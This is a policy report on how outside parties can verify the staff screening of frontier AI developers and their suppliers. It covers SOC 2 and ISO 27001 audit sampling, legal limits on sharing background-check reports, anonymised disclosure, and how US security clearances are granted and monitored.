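A powerful customer such as the Defense Department can obtain reports from companies with which it has no contract. The January 2025 guide required cloud providers to supply yearly audit reports on their subcontractors, including the companies that ran their data centres, though these reports covered financial controls rather than screening. GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* also describes a department memo ordering a review of cloud providers' insider-threat programmes.

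According to Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress has barred even the department from making clauses mandatory in commercial subcontracts unless they appear on an approved list. The same act may eventually bring some AI developers under stricter terms, since it calls for physical and cyber security requirements when the department buys AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

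Audit rights let a customer, or someone it appoints, check whether a supplier kept its promises. Large cloud providers rarely let ordinary customers do this in person. According to an older AWS white paper, customers can't visit AWS data centres, but AWS offers them outside auditors' reports. Those auditors check more than 2,600 requirements over a year, and may watch security camera feeds or interview staff about how they dispose of drives. Their reports may exclude subservice organisations, the outside companies a provider relies on.

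A frontier developer that rents a whole data centre is in a stronger position to negotiate than an ordinary customer. It could ask for a list of everyone whose badge or account gives access to its servers, with code numbers instead of names. The list would give each person's employer, the type and date of their check, and the date their access began. The developer would not see anyone's results or choose who worked there. An independent auditor could pick some of the code numbers and ask the employers for the matching files.

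The auditor could also compare the list with the door records. If 214 people entered the server room in March and the list named only 190 of them, the provider would have to explain who the other 24 were and who, if anyone, had vetted them.

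## How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test staff screening

AI developers and cloud providers usually offer their customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Under both schemes, companies are expected to check the backgrounds of their staff, and an outside auditor looks for evidence that they did. But neither scheme defines what a background check must include, and auditors often test only a sample of recent hires.

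### The two schemes

SOC 2 is an American scheme for companies that handle their customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports. The company hires and pays its own auditor. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company had suitable controls on a particular day. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often a year, so only a Type 2 report is evidence that the company carried out its checks.

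A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion, which can be favourable even if the auditor found that some controls had failed. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that the report is not a certification, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says the report is only for specified readers who know enough about the company's system to understand it. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get a copy.

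ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies that pass an audit against it receive a certificate. Two standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, publish the standard, but separate certification bodies carry out the audits. National accreditation bodies oversee most of these certification bodies. The auditors first read the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Companies share the certificate freely, but it is usually only a page or two long and lists the sites and activities it covers. The auditors give their findings to the company.

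### What each scheme asks for

SOC 2 covers screening under criterion CC1.4, which requires that a company "demonstrates a commitment to attract, develop, and retain competent individuals in alignment with objectives". Background checks, training and skills tests all count towards this. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as examples of what a company might do. Cloudaware's *CC1.4-5 Considers the Background of Individuals* reproduces the point on screening, in which the company considers the backgrounds of personnel, contractors and vendors' employees when deciding whether to employ or keep them.

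This point of focus covers many people but calls for little checking of each one. A company can consider someone's background by searching court records or by telephoning a former employer. The point of focus is also optional, because AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lets management adapt any point of focus that doesn't suit the company or consider something else instead.

ISO 27001's written requirements are stricter than SOC 2's. Its control 6.1, quoted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6*, calls for "background verification checks on all candidates to become personnel", before they join and on an ongoing basis. The checks must comply with the law and be proportional to the risk and to the sensitivity of the information the person will see. An auditor could therefore ask why a researcher who can copy the model weights went through the same check as a receptionist.

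ISO 27001 sets no minimum screening check, and a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its Statement of Applicability. *ISO 27001 Annex A Control 6.1*, a guide from the training company Advisera, recommends that larger companies write a screening procedure but notes that this is not mandatory.

### How a SOC 2 auditor tests the control

Management writes the control first. Suppose the San Francisco developer's control is to complete a background check on each new employee before their first day. The auditor decides whether this control would help meet CC1.4, then tests whether the developer completed the checks on time.

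The auditor asks human resources for a list of everyone the developer hired during the audit period. She should compare the list with another source, such as payroll, because she can't sample anyone who is missing from it. If the list has 400 names, she might draw 25 at random and ask for evidence that the screening vendor finished each check in time. The developer might send a screenshot from the vendor's website with the person's name, a date and the word "complete". Privacy law may prevent the developer from showing her more.

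If two of the 25 people sampled started work before their checks came back, the auditor records two exceptions, meaning cases in which the control did not work as described. Management can add an explanation. The auditor may still give a favourable opinion if she thinks other controls, such as interviews and training, are enough to meet the criterion. A customer who reads only the opinion would not learn about the two late checks.

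Whether a file passes depends heavily on how the control is worded. The same two files would have passed if the developer had left out "before their first day".

ISO auditors look for similar evidence. Maheshwari, an ISO 27001 consultant, advises companies to expect requests in the second stage of the audit for background check records and proof that departing staff lost their access promptly.

### What a clean sample can show

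Suppose a share *p* of the new hires never had a completed check. The chance that a random sample of *n* people includes none of them is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor samples 25 hires and finds a completed check for each, the upper bound on the share of all hires without one is about 11 percent. If the share were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would show no missing checks. The bound rises if the auditor finds a missing check.

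| Sample size | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

For the developer with 400 hires, a clean sample of 25 is compatible with about 43 people having no completed check. The real number is probably much lower, since most companies that buy background checks buy them routinely. But a single insider can steal the weights. If Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer, is the only hire who wasn't checked, the auditor has a 1 in 16 chance of picking her file.

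An auditor who picks 25 of 400 new hires at random may miss everyone with access to the model weights. If 20 of the 400 have that access, there is more than a one in four chance that the sample includes none of them.

Readers often can't calculate the bound, because auditors normally disclose the sample size only when they find exceptions. The formula also holds only if the auditor picked the names at random from a complete list. If the developer chose the 25 files, a clean result would be almost no evidence about the other 375.

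Even a very low bound concerns only whether the vendor completed a check, not whether its report was accurate.

### What the test leaves out

The auditor does not normally repeat the vendor's searches. A "complete" report might mean that the vendor searched one county's courts under one name, and it would pass even if it missed Calder's conviction under an earlier surname. A report that listed the conviction might also pass, because the vendor completed it. Unless the developer's control mentions adjudication (deciding whether a result rules someone out), the auditor has no particular reason to ask whether anyone read the report.

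A list of new hires also leaves out everyone who joined before the audit period. An engineer hired in 2019, four years before her employer's first SOC 2 audit, would never appear on such a list, though she might now have more access than anyone else. Someone who moved this year from sales to a team that handles the weights would not appear either. A control for regular re-checks would bring both employees into the test, but SOC 2 does not require one.

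Contractors may also be missing from the list, because human resources might include only the developer's own employees. In that case, Calder would not have been listed while she worked through a staffing agency. When the developer hired her permanently, she would have appeared only if someone recorded her as a new hire rather than a transfer.

A SOC 2 audit of an AI developer usually does not test the developer's cloud provider. Under the carve-out method, the developer's report lists the controls the developer expects the provider to have, but the auditor does not test them. To learn how the provider screens its technicians, a reader needs the provider's own SOC 2 report, which may also carve out the data-centre operator.

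### NIST's control and the AI schemes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. The catalogue's control PS-3 ties screening to access rather than to hiring, as does NIST 800-171, the standard on which xAI bases its security. An assessor could therefore start from the accounts on the system instead of a list of new hires. Those accounts would include the ones held by the contractor Calder, the engineer from 2019 and the former salesperson.

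PS-3 lets each organisation decide when to repeat screening and does not specify how thorough it must be. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* would have AI developers re-screen staff every 18 months at the lowest level of sensitivity and every 13 months at the highest, as well as when someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. It would allow provisional access during vetting only with extra safeguards. An auditor could test for each of these requirements because they are all tied to a date or an event.

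| | SOC 2, CC1.4 | ISO 27001, control 6.1 | NIST 800-53, PS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the company should screen | Staff, contractors and vendors' employees, as an optional point of focus | Everyone who is about to join | Everyone who gets access to the system |
| When | Management decides | Before joining, then on an ongoing basis | Before access, then under conditions the organisation sets |
| Minimum depth | None | None, but proportional to risk | None |
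| Usual result | Auditor's report with an opinion | Certificate | Assessment under a government programme or contract |

Schemes written for AI have concentrated on the technology. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote the questionnaire that asks cloud providers whether they have a screening policy. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) adapts the alliance's controls to companies that train models and calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. It advises focusing risk-based assessments on training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance.

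In October 2026 the AICPA announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the certification reviews the business risks of AI systems and agents.

A certificate for frontier developers could require a minimum check for everyone with access to the weights, but an industry scheme is unlikely to be that strict. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared voluntary industry certification with standards enforced by a government agency. They rated the security that industry certification would achieve as medium-low, because the people running a voluntary scheme have a reason to keep its requirements lenient to attract participants. They rated the government option high, because an agency could inspect sites, run its own simulated attacks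 and suspend a developer's operations. They also thought that companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them. The ratings are their own judgments, based on interviews and on seven existing US schemes in industries such as nuclear power and health care.

### What developers hold

By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI listed Type 2 SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates on their public security pages. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have held both for their cloud businesses for years.

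These lists show that an audit took place but omit the tests, so the public can't learn whether the auditor sampled background checks or found exceptions. Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, a short version of the SOC 2 report for general readers that leaves out the individual tests and results.

The audits may not cover the most sensitive systems. A SOC 2 report covers a particular service, and OpenAI's covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Those products run on trained models, so some people with access to weights probably work on systems within the audit's scope. The cluster where researchers train the next model holds no customer data and could lawfully be left out of the audit. The hiring control might still cover those researchers, because companies often use one screening process for everyone, but a reader would need the full report to find out.

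Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had also obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. That standard calls for companies to document the skills of the people who work on AI, but it has no equivalent of control 6.1, ISO 27001's control on staff screening.

### How reliable the audits are

US accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must have another accountant review a selection of their work every three years. The AICPA's figures for 2025, reproduced in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026), cover 216 SOC reports of all types. Reviewers judged that 34, or 16 percent, did not meet professional standards in all material respects. The rate for all kinds of accounting work was 10 percent. A substandard audit gives a reader less reason to believe that the company's controls worked, though it doesn't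 show that they failed.

The true rate could be lower than 16 percent, because reviewers tend to look harder at risky work, or higher, because they miss problems. The AICPA has specialists re-examine some of the audits that peer reviewers have already seen. In the random part of its 2025 sample, which was still incomplete, the specialists found 16 of 42 audits substandard, and the original reviewers had caught only 5 of those 16. These re-examinations usually concern pension plans and government spending, though the AICPA increased the number on SOC 2 in 2025.

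Two of the problems that peer reviewers missed in SOC reports are relevant to staff screening. Some auditors had not properly tested whether controls worked, or had not documented the tests. Others had marked a criterion "not applicable" when an outside supplier was responsible for it, so a report could omit a cloud provider's staff without the reader noticing.

Much of the recent concern is about speed. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect audit evidence automatically, and some promise a SOC 2 report within weeks and refer customers to particular accounting firms. These tools can improve an audit by reading the status of every background check instead of 25. But Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry, which for screening would mean asking the head of human resources whether the company checks everyone and accepting the answer.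 Linford & Company, an audit firm, complained to state regulators in February 2026 that some auditors approve whatever the software marks as passing. Linford competes with those auditors and charges more, so it has an interest in criticizing them, but the AICPA shares some of the worry. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) tells accountants that a deal with a software company threatens their independence if it limits the evidence they can obtain or the problems they can report.

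In the best-known recent case, which is still unproven, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused the software company Delve of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (*Delve*, March 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Similar wording alone would not prove fraud, because companies that use the same software often adopt the same controls. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denied the claims, saying it supplied only templates and independent auditors were responsible for the opinions. The AICPA says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. Neither the AICPA nor any regulator appears to have published a finding.

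In another case, the certifier was allegedly a sham. SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026) describes a chief executive who wanted a $10.7 million contract to supply a data centre to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's inspector general found that he had created an organisation that supposedly audited data centres, and had drafted its letters giving his own site the highest rating. Five years later he had an employee send the commission an updated letter. A grand jury indicted him in 2024, but he has not been convicted. Under an agreement filed in January 2026, prosecutors deferred the case and he must pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty.

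Prosecutors have also brought charges over a genuine audit. Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* describes the December 2025 indictment of a former manager at a government contractor, who allegedly misrepresented the security of the contractor's cloud platform and obstructed a federal audit.

Frontier developers can afford careful auditors, so cheap or invented reports are probably a bigger danger among their smaller suppliers, such as staffing firms. A customer can look up an accounting firm's licence, ask for its latest peer review and confirm that an accreditation body recognises the issuer of an ISO certificate. Copied audit work is harder to spot. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) advises reviewers who suspect copying to compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 audits, looking for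 identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A customer usually has only one supplier's report, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid comparing it with anyone else's.

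## Showing background-check results to an outside reviewer

An auditor who tests staff screening may see only a screenshot marked "complete". A reviewer needs more of the file to tell how thorough the check was or whether anyone acted on the result. How much a developer can lawfully show depends on who is asking, where the employee works and which vendor supplied the report.

Suppose Ruth Calder's fraud conviction is only four years old. The vendor's report lists it, and the San Francisco developer considered it but still gave her access to the model weights. An independent evaluator invited by the developer to assess its security now asks to read Calder's report.

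### Permissible purposes

Under the FCRA, a vendor may supply a report only for a permissible purpose listed in the statute. These purposes include credit, insurance, employment, a court order and the written instructions of the person concerned, but not auditing an employer. The statute also forbids anyone to "use or obtain" a report for an unlisted purpose.

The developer had an employment purpose, which the U.S. Code defines as evaluating someone for hiring, promotion, reassignment or retention. The evaluator does not have that purpose, because she is judging the developer rather than deciding whether Calder keeps her job.

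An auditor who works as the developer's agent has a stronger legal basis for seeing background-check reports. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), a non-binding staff report, an agent may obtain a report on behalf of someone who has a permissible purpose, as a detective agency does when it investigates a client's prospective employee. The developer could therefore hire a firm to reread its files and advise it on who should keep access to the weights. A court might not accept that the firm was acting as an agent if its job were to publish a verdict on the developer. This creates a trade-off, because an auditor who is clearly the developer's agent is not very independent.

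Calder can remove the FCRA problem by giving the vendor clear written instructions to send the evaluator a report. Federal Trade Commission staff accepted "I authorize you to procure a consumer report on me" as clear enough, but not a signature under a sentence noting that reports "may be obtained". The developer can also give Calder a copy of her report, and the FCRA does not stop her from showing it to the evaluator.

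It is less clear whether the developer can show the report without her permission. The FCRA has no general ban on employers sharing reports, but a court could find that the evaluator had "obtained" the report without a permissible purpose. The Commission's staff advised vendors to make customers promise to share a report only with its subject or with another party that has the same purpose in the same transaction. Most developers will therefore have signed a contract that covers sharing.

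### The vendor's contract

Vendors' contracts differ sharply on audits. Checkr's *Services Agreement* requires customers to keep reports strictly confidential but makes an exception for "auditing or other non-FCRA purposes". A developer that buys from Checkr could show the evaluator a report without breaking that clause, but a contract cannot add to the FCRA's permissible purposes.

HireRight's *Service Agreement* (2016), a form dated September 2015, instead bars customers from giving an auditor access to reports unless the law requires it and HireRight also consents. Customers who learn of an outside audit involving HireRight's reports must tell the company promptly. In HireRight's *Subscriber Compliance Certification*, the customer promises to be the report's only user. The *Service Agreement* also forbids customers to pass on HireRight's summary of its rules for matching records to people.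 An outside reviewer would need that summary to judge how likely HireRight was to miss a conviction.

The sample clauses in Law Insider's *Limit Distribution Outside of Organization* are nearly as strict, allowing disclosure only where the law requires it or where the employer must show the report to someone it may reject.

Calder's consent does not change any of these contracts, because she is not a party to them. The developer would have to negotiate with the vendor. Calder could still give the reviewer her own copy, since she never promised the vendor confidentiality.

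### Reports on suspected misconduct

The FCRA's exclusion for misconduct investigations would let the developer have Calder investigated in secret, but it limits who may see the report. The law firm Littler says that the report may go to the employer, the employer's agent, government agencies or anyone else to whom the law requires disclosure, and that showing it to others may forfeit the exclusion. If that happened, the developer would hold an ordinary consumer report that it had obtained without the required notice and consent.

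*Background Screening*, a note by another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, calls exceptions like this one "limited and narrow", so a developer would be unwise to test the limits of this one for a voluntary review. The evaluator could instead ask how many investigations the developer opened last year, what prompted them and how quickly it restricted the access of those under investigation.

### California privacy law and restricted records

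The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also protects employees. Larger companies must tell staff why they collect personal information and limit its use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The act does not forbid a company from sharing information with an outside reviewer for a purpose it has disclosed, though the company should have a contract that limits what the reviewer does with it. The CCPA exempts much of what employers and vendors do with background reports, but only as long as the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) authorises it.

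California's constitution also gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against private companies. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the reasons for it. A developer that let one evaluator read a redacted file under a confidentiality agreement would have a much better defence than one that published a list of names.

Some records have stricter rules of their own:

| Record | Who else may see it | Effect of the employee's consent |
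|---|---|---|
| Results of a medical examination for the job | Under federal disability law, only certain managers, first-aid staff and government investigators | California accepts a signed authorisation, but the federal law has no exception for audits |
| FBI record supplied for a job or licence | Only organisations authorised to receive it | None, though employees can order and share their own copies |
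| UK standard or enhanced criminal record certificate | Staff who need it for their duties, and some public authorities | Written consent makes disclosure lawful |

The FBI rule comes closest here to an absolute bar. It rarely affects frontier developers, because they generally cannot get FBI records on their staff, but it can affect their suppliers. California's regulator of security guards receives their fingerprint results and lists licensed guards in a public register, so the evaluator can easily look up a guard's licence instead of seeing the record.

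The British restriction does not cover the basic certificate that an AI researcher in London would normally have. Data-protection law covers that one.

Background reports can also contain medical information, since some vendors add drug-test results. The FCRA requires specific written consent before a vendor supplies medical information to an employer, and whoever receives it must keep it confidential. The developer should remove it before any outsider reads the file, because an evaluator would learn almost nothing from it about the quality of the vetting.

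### Staff in Europe

In Europe, an employee's consent is a weak legal basis for sharing background-check results. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and regulators doubt that most employees can freely refuse their employer. An engineer in London may suspect that she will lose access to the model weights if she refuses. Even if she agrees, she can withdraw her consent at any time, including during the review. Consent is more convincing if the employer never learns who refused.

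A developer would more often rely on its legitimate interests, such as showing that it protects its weights. It has to show that sharing the information is necessary for that interest and that the employee's interests do not outweigh it. If the date a check was completed would answer the evaluator's question, sharing the report is not necessary. Because the developer collected the information to make a hiring decision, it may reuse that information only for a compatible purpose. It would have a stronger case if it had told staff from the start that independent reviewers might examine its vetting. The limits in Article 10 also apply to criminal records.

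If the evaluator opens a file held in London on her laptop in California, the developer has transferred personal data abroad, even if she saves nothing. The developer would need a legal mechanism for the transfer, such as the regulators' standard contract terms. She could avoid most of this by reading the file in London and leaving with notes that identify nobody.

### Regulators and the public

A regulator that can legally demand documents can see more than an evaluator invited by the developer. It should usually ask the developer for the report, because the background-check vendor may not be allowed to supply it. The Commission's staff considered an agency subpoena a court order only if a judge signed it. The statute now also allows disclosure under two kinds of administrative subpoena, used in investigations of matters such as money laundering and health-care fraud, but neither fits a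 review of an AI developer's vetting.

California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can issue investigative subpoenas, and the European Commission can request information under the AI Act. A developer could not use its vendor's objection as grounds to refuse a valid demand, since a private contract does not override the law. The developer might still dispute whether the regulator needed every name.

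The public has no comparable right. The Commission's staff ruled out supplying a report to a journalist for an article. Unless employees choose to publish their own reports, the public must rely on figures that don't identify anyone and on the findings of people who have seen more.

### Redacted files and vendor certificates

The evaluator can learn a lot without reading anyone's results. For a redacted review, she picks code numbers from the list of accounts that can access the model weights. The developer's staff pull the matching files and black out names, dates of birth and results. She reads the files at the developer's office and takes no copies.

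Each file would show the reviewer that a report exists, which courts the vendor searched, and whether the report arrived before the person got access. If the file includes the developer's decision, she can also see who made it and when. But with the names blacked out, she cannot be sure that each file belongs to the person whose code she picked. She could ask a few of the employees to come in and identify their own files, if they are willing.

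Redacting a report does not satisfy every contract, since HireRight's 2015 form forbids customers from disclosing a report even "in part". The evaluator could still read the developer's own paperwork, including the signed consent and the hiring decision, as long as the paperwork does not repeat the report's contents. HireRight requires customers to keep consent forms for at least five years, so many of them should still exist.

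A developer could alter its own paperwork, so a certificate sent straight from the vendor to the evaluator is better evidence that a check took place. The certificate could give the code number, the dates the vendor received and finished the order, and the courts whose records it searched.

The FCRA's definition of a consumer report covers any communication from a vendor that bears on someone's character or reputation and helps to decide whether they are eligible for a job. The Commission's staff applied the definition even to a bare list of names, if everyone on it had met a test used in eligibility decisions. By that reasoning, a list of engineers with "clear" reports would itself be a set of consumer reports, but a list of engineers whose searches the vendor had finished, whatever the results, probably would not be.

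The vendor also needs its customer's permission to send anything. Checkr, for example, commits to processing customers' data only for the purposes in their agreement, so the developer might have to amend that agreement to allow certificates for the evaluator.

Even a genuine certificate does not prove that the vendor checked the right person, and HireRight makes its customers responsible for confirming applicants' identities.

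### How a table of results can identify one person

Counts are the easiest evidence to publish. The developer counts how many people with access to the model weights on a particular day had a completed check before they got access, how many had one afterwards and how many never had one. Because these are the developer's own figures, they prove little unless the evaluator recounts them from the coded files.

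Counts of results need more care than counts of completed checks. Suppose the developer publishes this table:

| Team | People with weight access | Reports that listed a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 46 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 2 |
| Security | 13 | 0 |
| Key management | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 92 | 5 |

Calder and one colleague make up the key-management team. The table contains no names, but the colleague knows that his own report was clear, so he now knows that Calder has a conviction. The developer would never have let him read this in her file.

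Hiding the figure for key management would not help, because anyone could subtract the other teams' four convictions from the total of five. The developer could merge key management with infrastructure, which gives 33 people and three convictions. This protects Calder until the developer updates the table. If one person joins the merged group the next month and the figures rise to 34 people and four convictions, colleagues can work out that the newcomer has a conviction. It would be safer to publish only the company-wide total, once a year, and let the evaluator examine the breakdown in confidence.

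A zero can also reveal something about every person in a group. Anyone who reads the table learns that none of the 13 people in security had a conviction on their report. Few of them would mind that, but they might mind if the column counted people who had passed a drug test and their team's figure was zero.

Some contracts restrict the disclosure of even aggregate figures. Experian's *Review and Receipt of Notice to Users* forbids customers to disclose credit information or anything "derived from it", which could cover the number of engineers with large debts. This restriction would not apply to the dates on which the developer ordered its criminal checks.

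### A second check on volunteers

None of this evidence shows whether the original reports were accurate. The evaluator could test that by having a second vendor check some of the same people.

The reviewer would pick employees at random from the access list and invite them herself, so the developer would not learn who refused. Each volunteer would sign instructions for the second vendor to send her a report, and those instructions would supply the permissible purpose. The volunteers would also give her their own copies of the first report, so the developer would not have to disclose anything. She would look for records that appear in one report but not the other, and check those records with the court to find out which vendor was right.

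The developer should not receive the individual results. If it used them to decide who kept their access, the exercise would become an employment check, and the developer would have to follow the fair-chance procedure. Employees would also have more reason to refuse.

Suppose the evaluator invites 60 people, 45 agree and the second vendor finds nothing that the first one missed. By the formula for clean audit samples, the first vendor could still have missed a reportable conviction for about 6 percent of people like these 45. The result is only weak evidence about the other 15, since people with a missed conviction have the most reason to decline, so the evaluator should publish the number of refusals alongside it. The second vendor will also repeat the first one's mistakes if both search the same incomplete court index.

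The evaluator faces a harder problem if the second vendor finds that a volunteer was recently convicted of stealing trade secrets. She has promised the volunteer confidentiality, but the developer has given that person access to its weights. She could tell the developer that its vendor missed a serious conviction without saying whose it was. The developer could then order new checks on everyone with access, following the usual rules. The evaluator should explain this possibility to volunteers before they sign.

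### Whether privacy law justifies a refusal

Developers have good reasons to keep individual results from outsiders. A file showing which engineers can copy the weights, and which of them have debts or convictions, would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. Each additional reader could also leak it. Sharing results could hold up the developer's hiring too, because HireRight's form allows it to suspend a customer's account if it reasonably suspects misuse of its reports.

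These reasons are much weaker when the evaluator asks only whether checks took place. The date Calder got access is in the developer's own records and is not part of a consumer report. The CCPA does not cover properly aggregated information, and the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous figures. A developer with 92 people who can reach its weights could almost certainly publish how many of them had a completed check before getting access. If it refused, citing privacy law, it would probably be wrong, unless so few people lacked a check that colleagues could guess who they were.

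The contractual limits are also partly the developer's choice. HireRight's 2015 form describes a service that lets a client read reports on its suppliers' workers to audit them, if the supplier agrees. A frontier developer could ask its vendor for a similar clause covering an independent evaluator.

The developer could also ask new American staff for permission when it hires them. The permission should be on a separate form, because the FCRA requires the document announcing a background check to contain almost nothing else. The developer would have to ask Calder and everyone else already on the access list individually, and accept that some will say no.

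## How government security clearances work and can be checked

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that it may give someone classified information. The government makes the decision under published criteria and records it in a central database. By contrast, an outside evaluator has to negotiate for nearly every record of how an AI developer vetted its staff. Most people at frontier developers can't get a clearance, but clearances are the best available example of vetting that someone other than the employer can check.

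### From sponsor to decision

Suppose a federal agency gives the San Francisco developer a classified contract, and Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer with a nine-year-old fraud conviction, needs to read secret documents for the work. The developer asks the government to investigate her, and she fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. The form asks about felony charges of any age, even if a court has sealed the record. A knowingly false answer is a federal crime.

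Calder also gives her fingerprints for an FBI search. The government next runs quick checks of her credit, citizenship and entries in federal financial and law-enforcement databases, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. If these checks raise no concerns, it may give her temporary access while the full investigation continues. The federal rule for contractors normally limits temporary access to a year (eCFR, the online edition of US regulations).

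An investigator then checks Calder's answers, collects records and, if the job requires it, interviews her and people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. Some intelligence agencies add a lie-detector test or a psychological examination.

The next step is adjudication, in which a trained government official judges the file under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4, 2017). The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

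Calder's fraud falls under the guideline on criminal conduct. The adjudicator considers how serious it was, how long ago it happened, how old she was, whether she has changed and whether anyone could use it to pressure her. Nine years without further trouble would help her. Hiding the conviction when she fills in the form might hurt her more than the conviction itself, because the guidelines treat deliberate falsification as a sign that someone may not protect secrets.

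Under California's fair-chance law, an employer must justify rejecting Calder over a conviction. The clearance guidelines instead put the burden on her, because adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Adjudicators can also grant her a clearance with a warning, or with a formal exception if the government can manage a specific risk.

The guideline on foreign influence would affect many AI researchers. Contact with relatives abroad counts against an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and deep ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour. According to the guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators can look only for signs of disloyalty.

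If the government intends to refuse Calder a clearance, she can contest the decision. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) gives contractors' employees written reasons and the chance of a hearing. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely reconsider whether an applicant is trustworthy.

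To read classified information, Calder must hold a clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and need that particular information for her work.

### Checks after approval

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years, but it now relies on continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. According to Walsh and colleagues, the automated checks in continuous vetting cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and agency-specific information. If police arrest a clearance holder, an alert could reach a security official within days, whereas the old system might have missed the arrest for years. Clearance holders still fill in a new questionnaire every five years.

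Databases miss a great deal, so Calder must also report certain changes in her own life and worrying behaviour by others. The developer must report adverse information about its cleared staff, even after they leave, but may not pass on rumours. It must also report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger trying to get information out of Calder, and tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its sites. Courts have held that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports that the rules require.

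The government tells the developer when it grants, denies, suspends or revokes a clearance, but doesn't share the investigation file. The developer's security officer may read an employee's SF-86, the clearance questionnaire, only to check that it is complete, and can't share the answers within the company. The officer could therefore know that an employee has a fraud conviction and be unable to tell the manager who decides whether that employee can copy the model weights.

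### Times, costs and numbers

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives DCSA's average times for contractors' staff in April to June 2026:

| Phase | Secret clearance | Top secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudicators now take longer over a case than investigators do. In March, an industry member of NISPPAC, the committee where contractors and officials discuss industrial security, asked DCSA to explain why adjudication times were rising (NISPPAC, 2026). Intelligence agencies are slower still, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives applicants an average of nine to twelve months.

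Across government, the time for high-risk cases, which include top secret clearances, fell from 220 days in mid-2025 to 148 in early 2026, against a target of 75. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of vetting reform. They leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so they are not comparable with the contractors' averages. DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases in mid-2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the summer.

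The government pays for the investigations, and DCSA spent about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on personnel vetting in the early 2020s. An employer's main cost comes from waiting for the clearance. If the developer hired Calder at $300,000 a year solely for top secret work and she waited 243 days, it would pay her about $200,000 before she could start that work.

ClearanceJobs reports that roughly 984,000 contractor employees are in continuous vetting, about a quarter of the people enrolled at the current standard. That implies a total of nearly four million people, though some of them probably hold public trust positions that don't require a clearance.

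### Why most AI lab staff have no clearance

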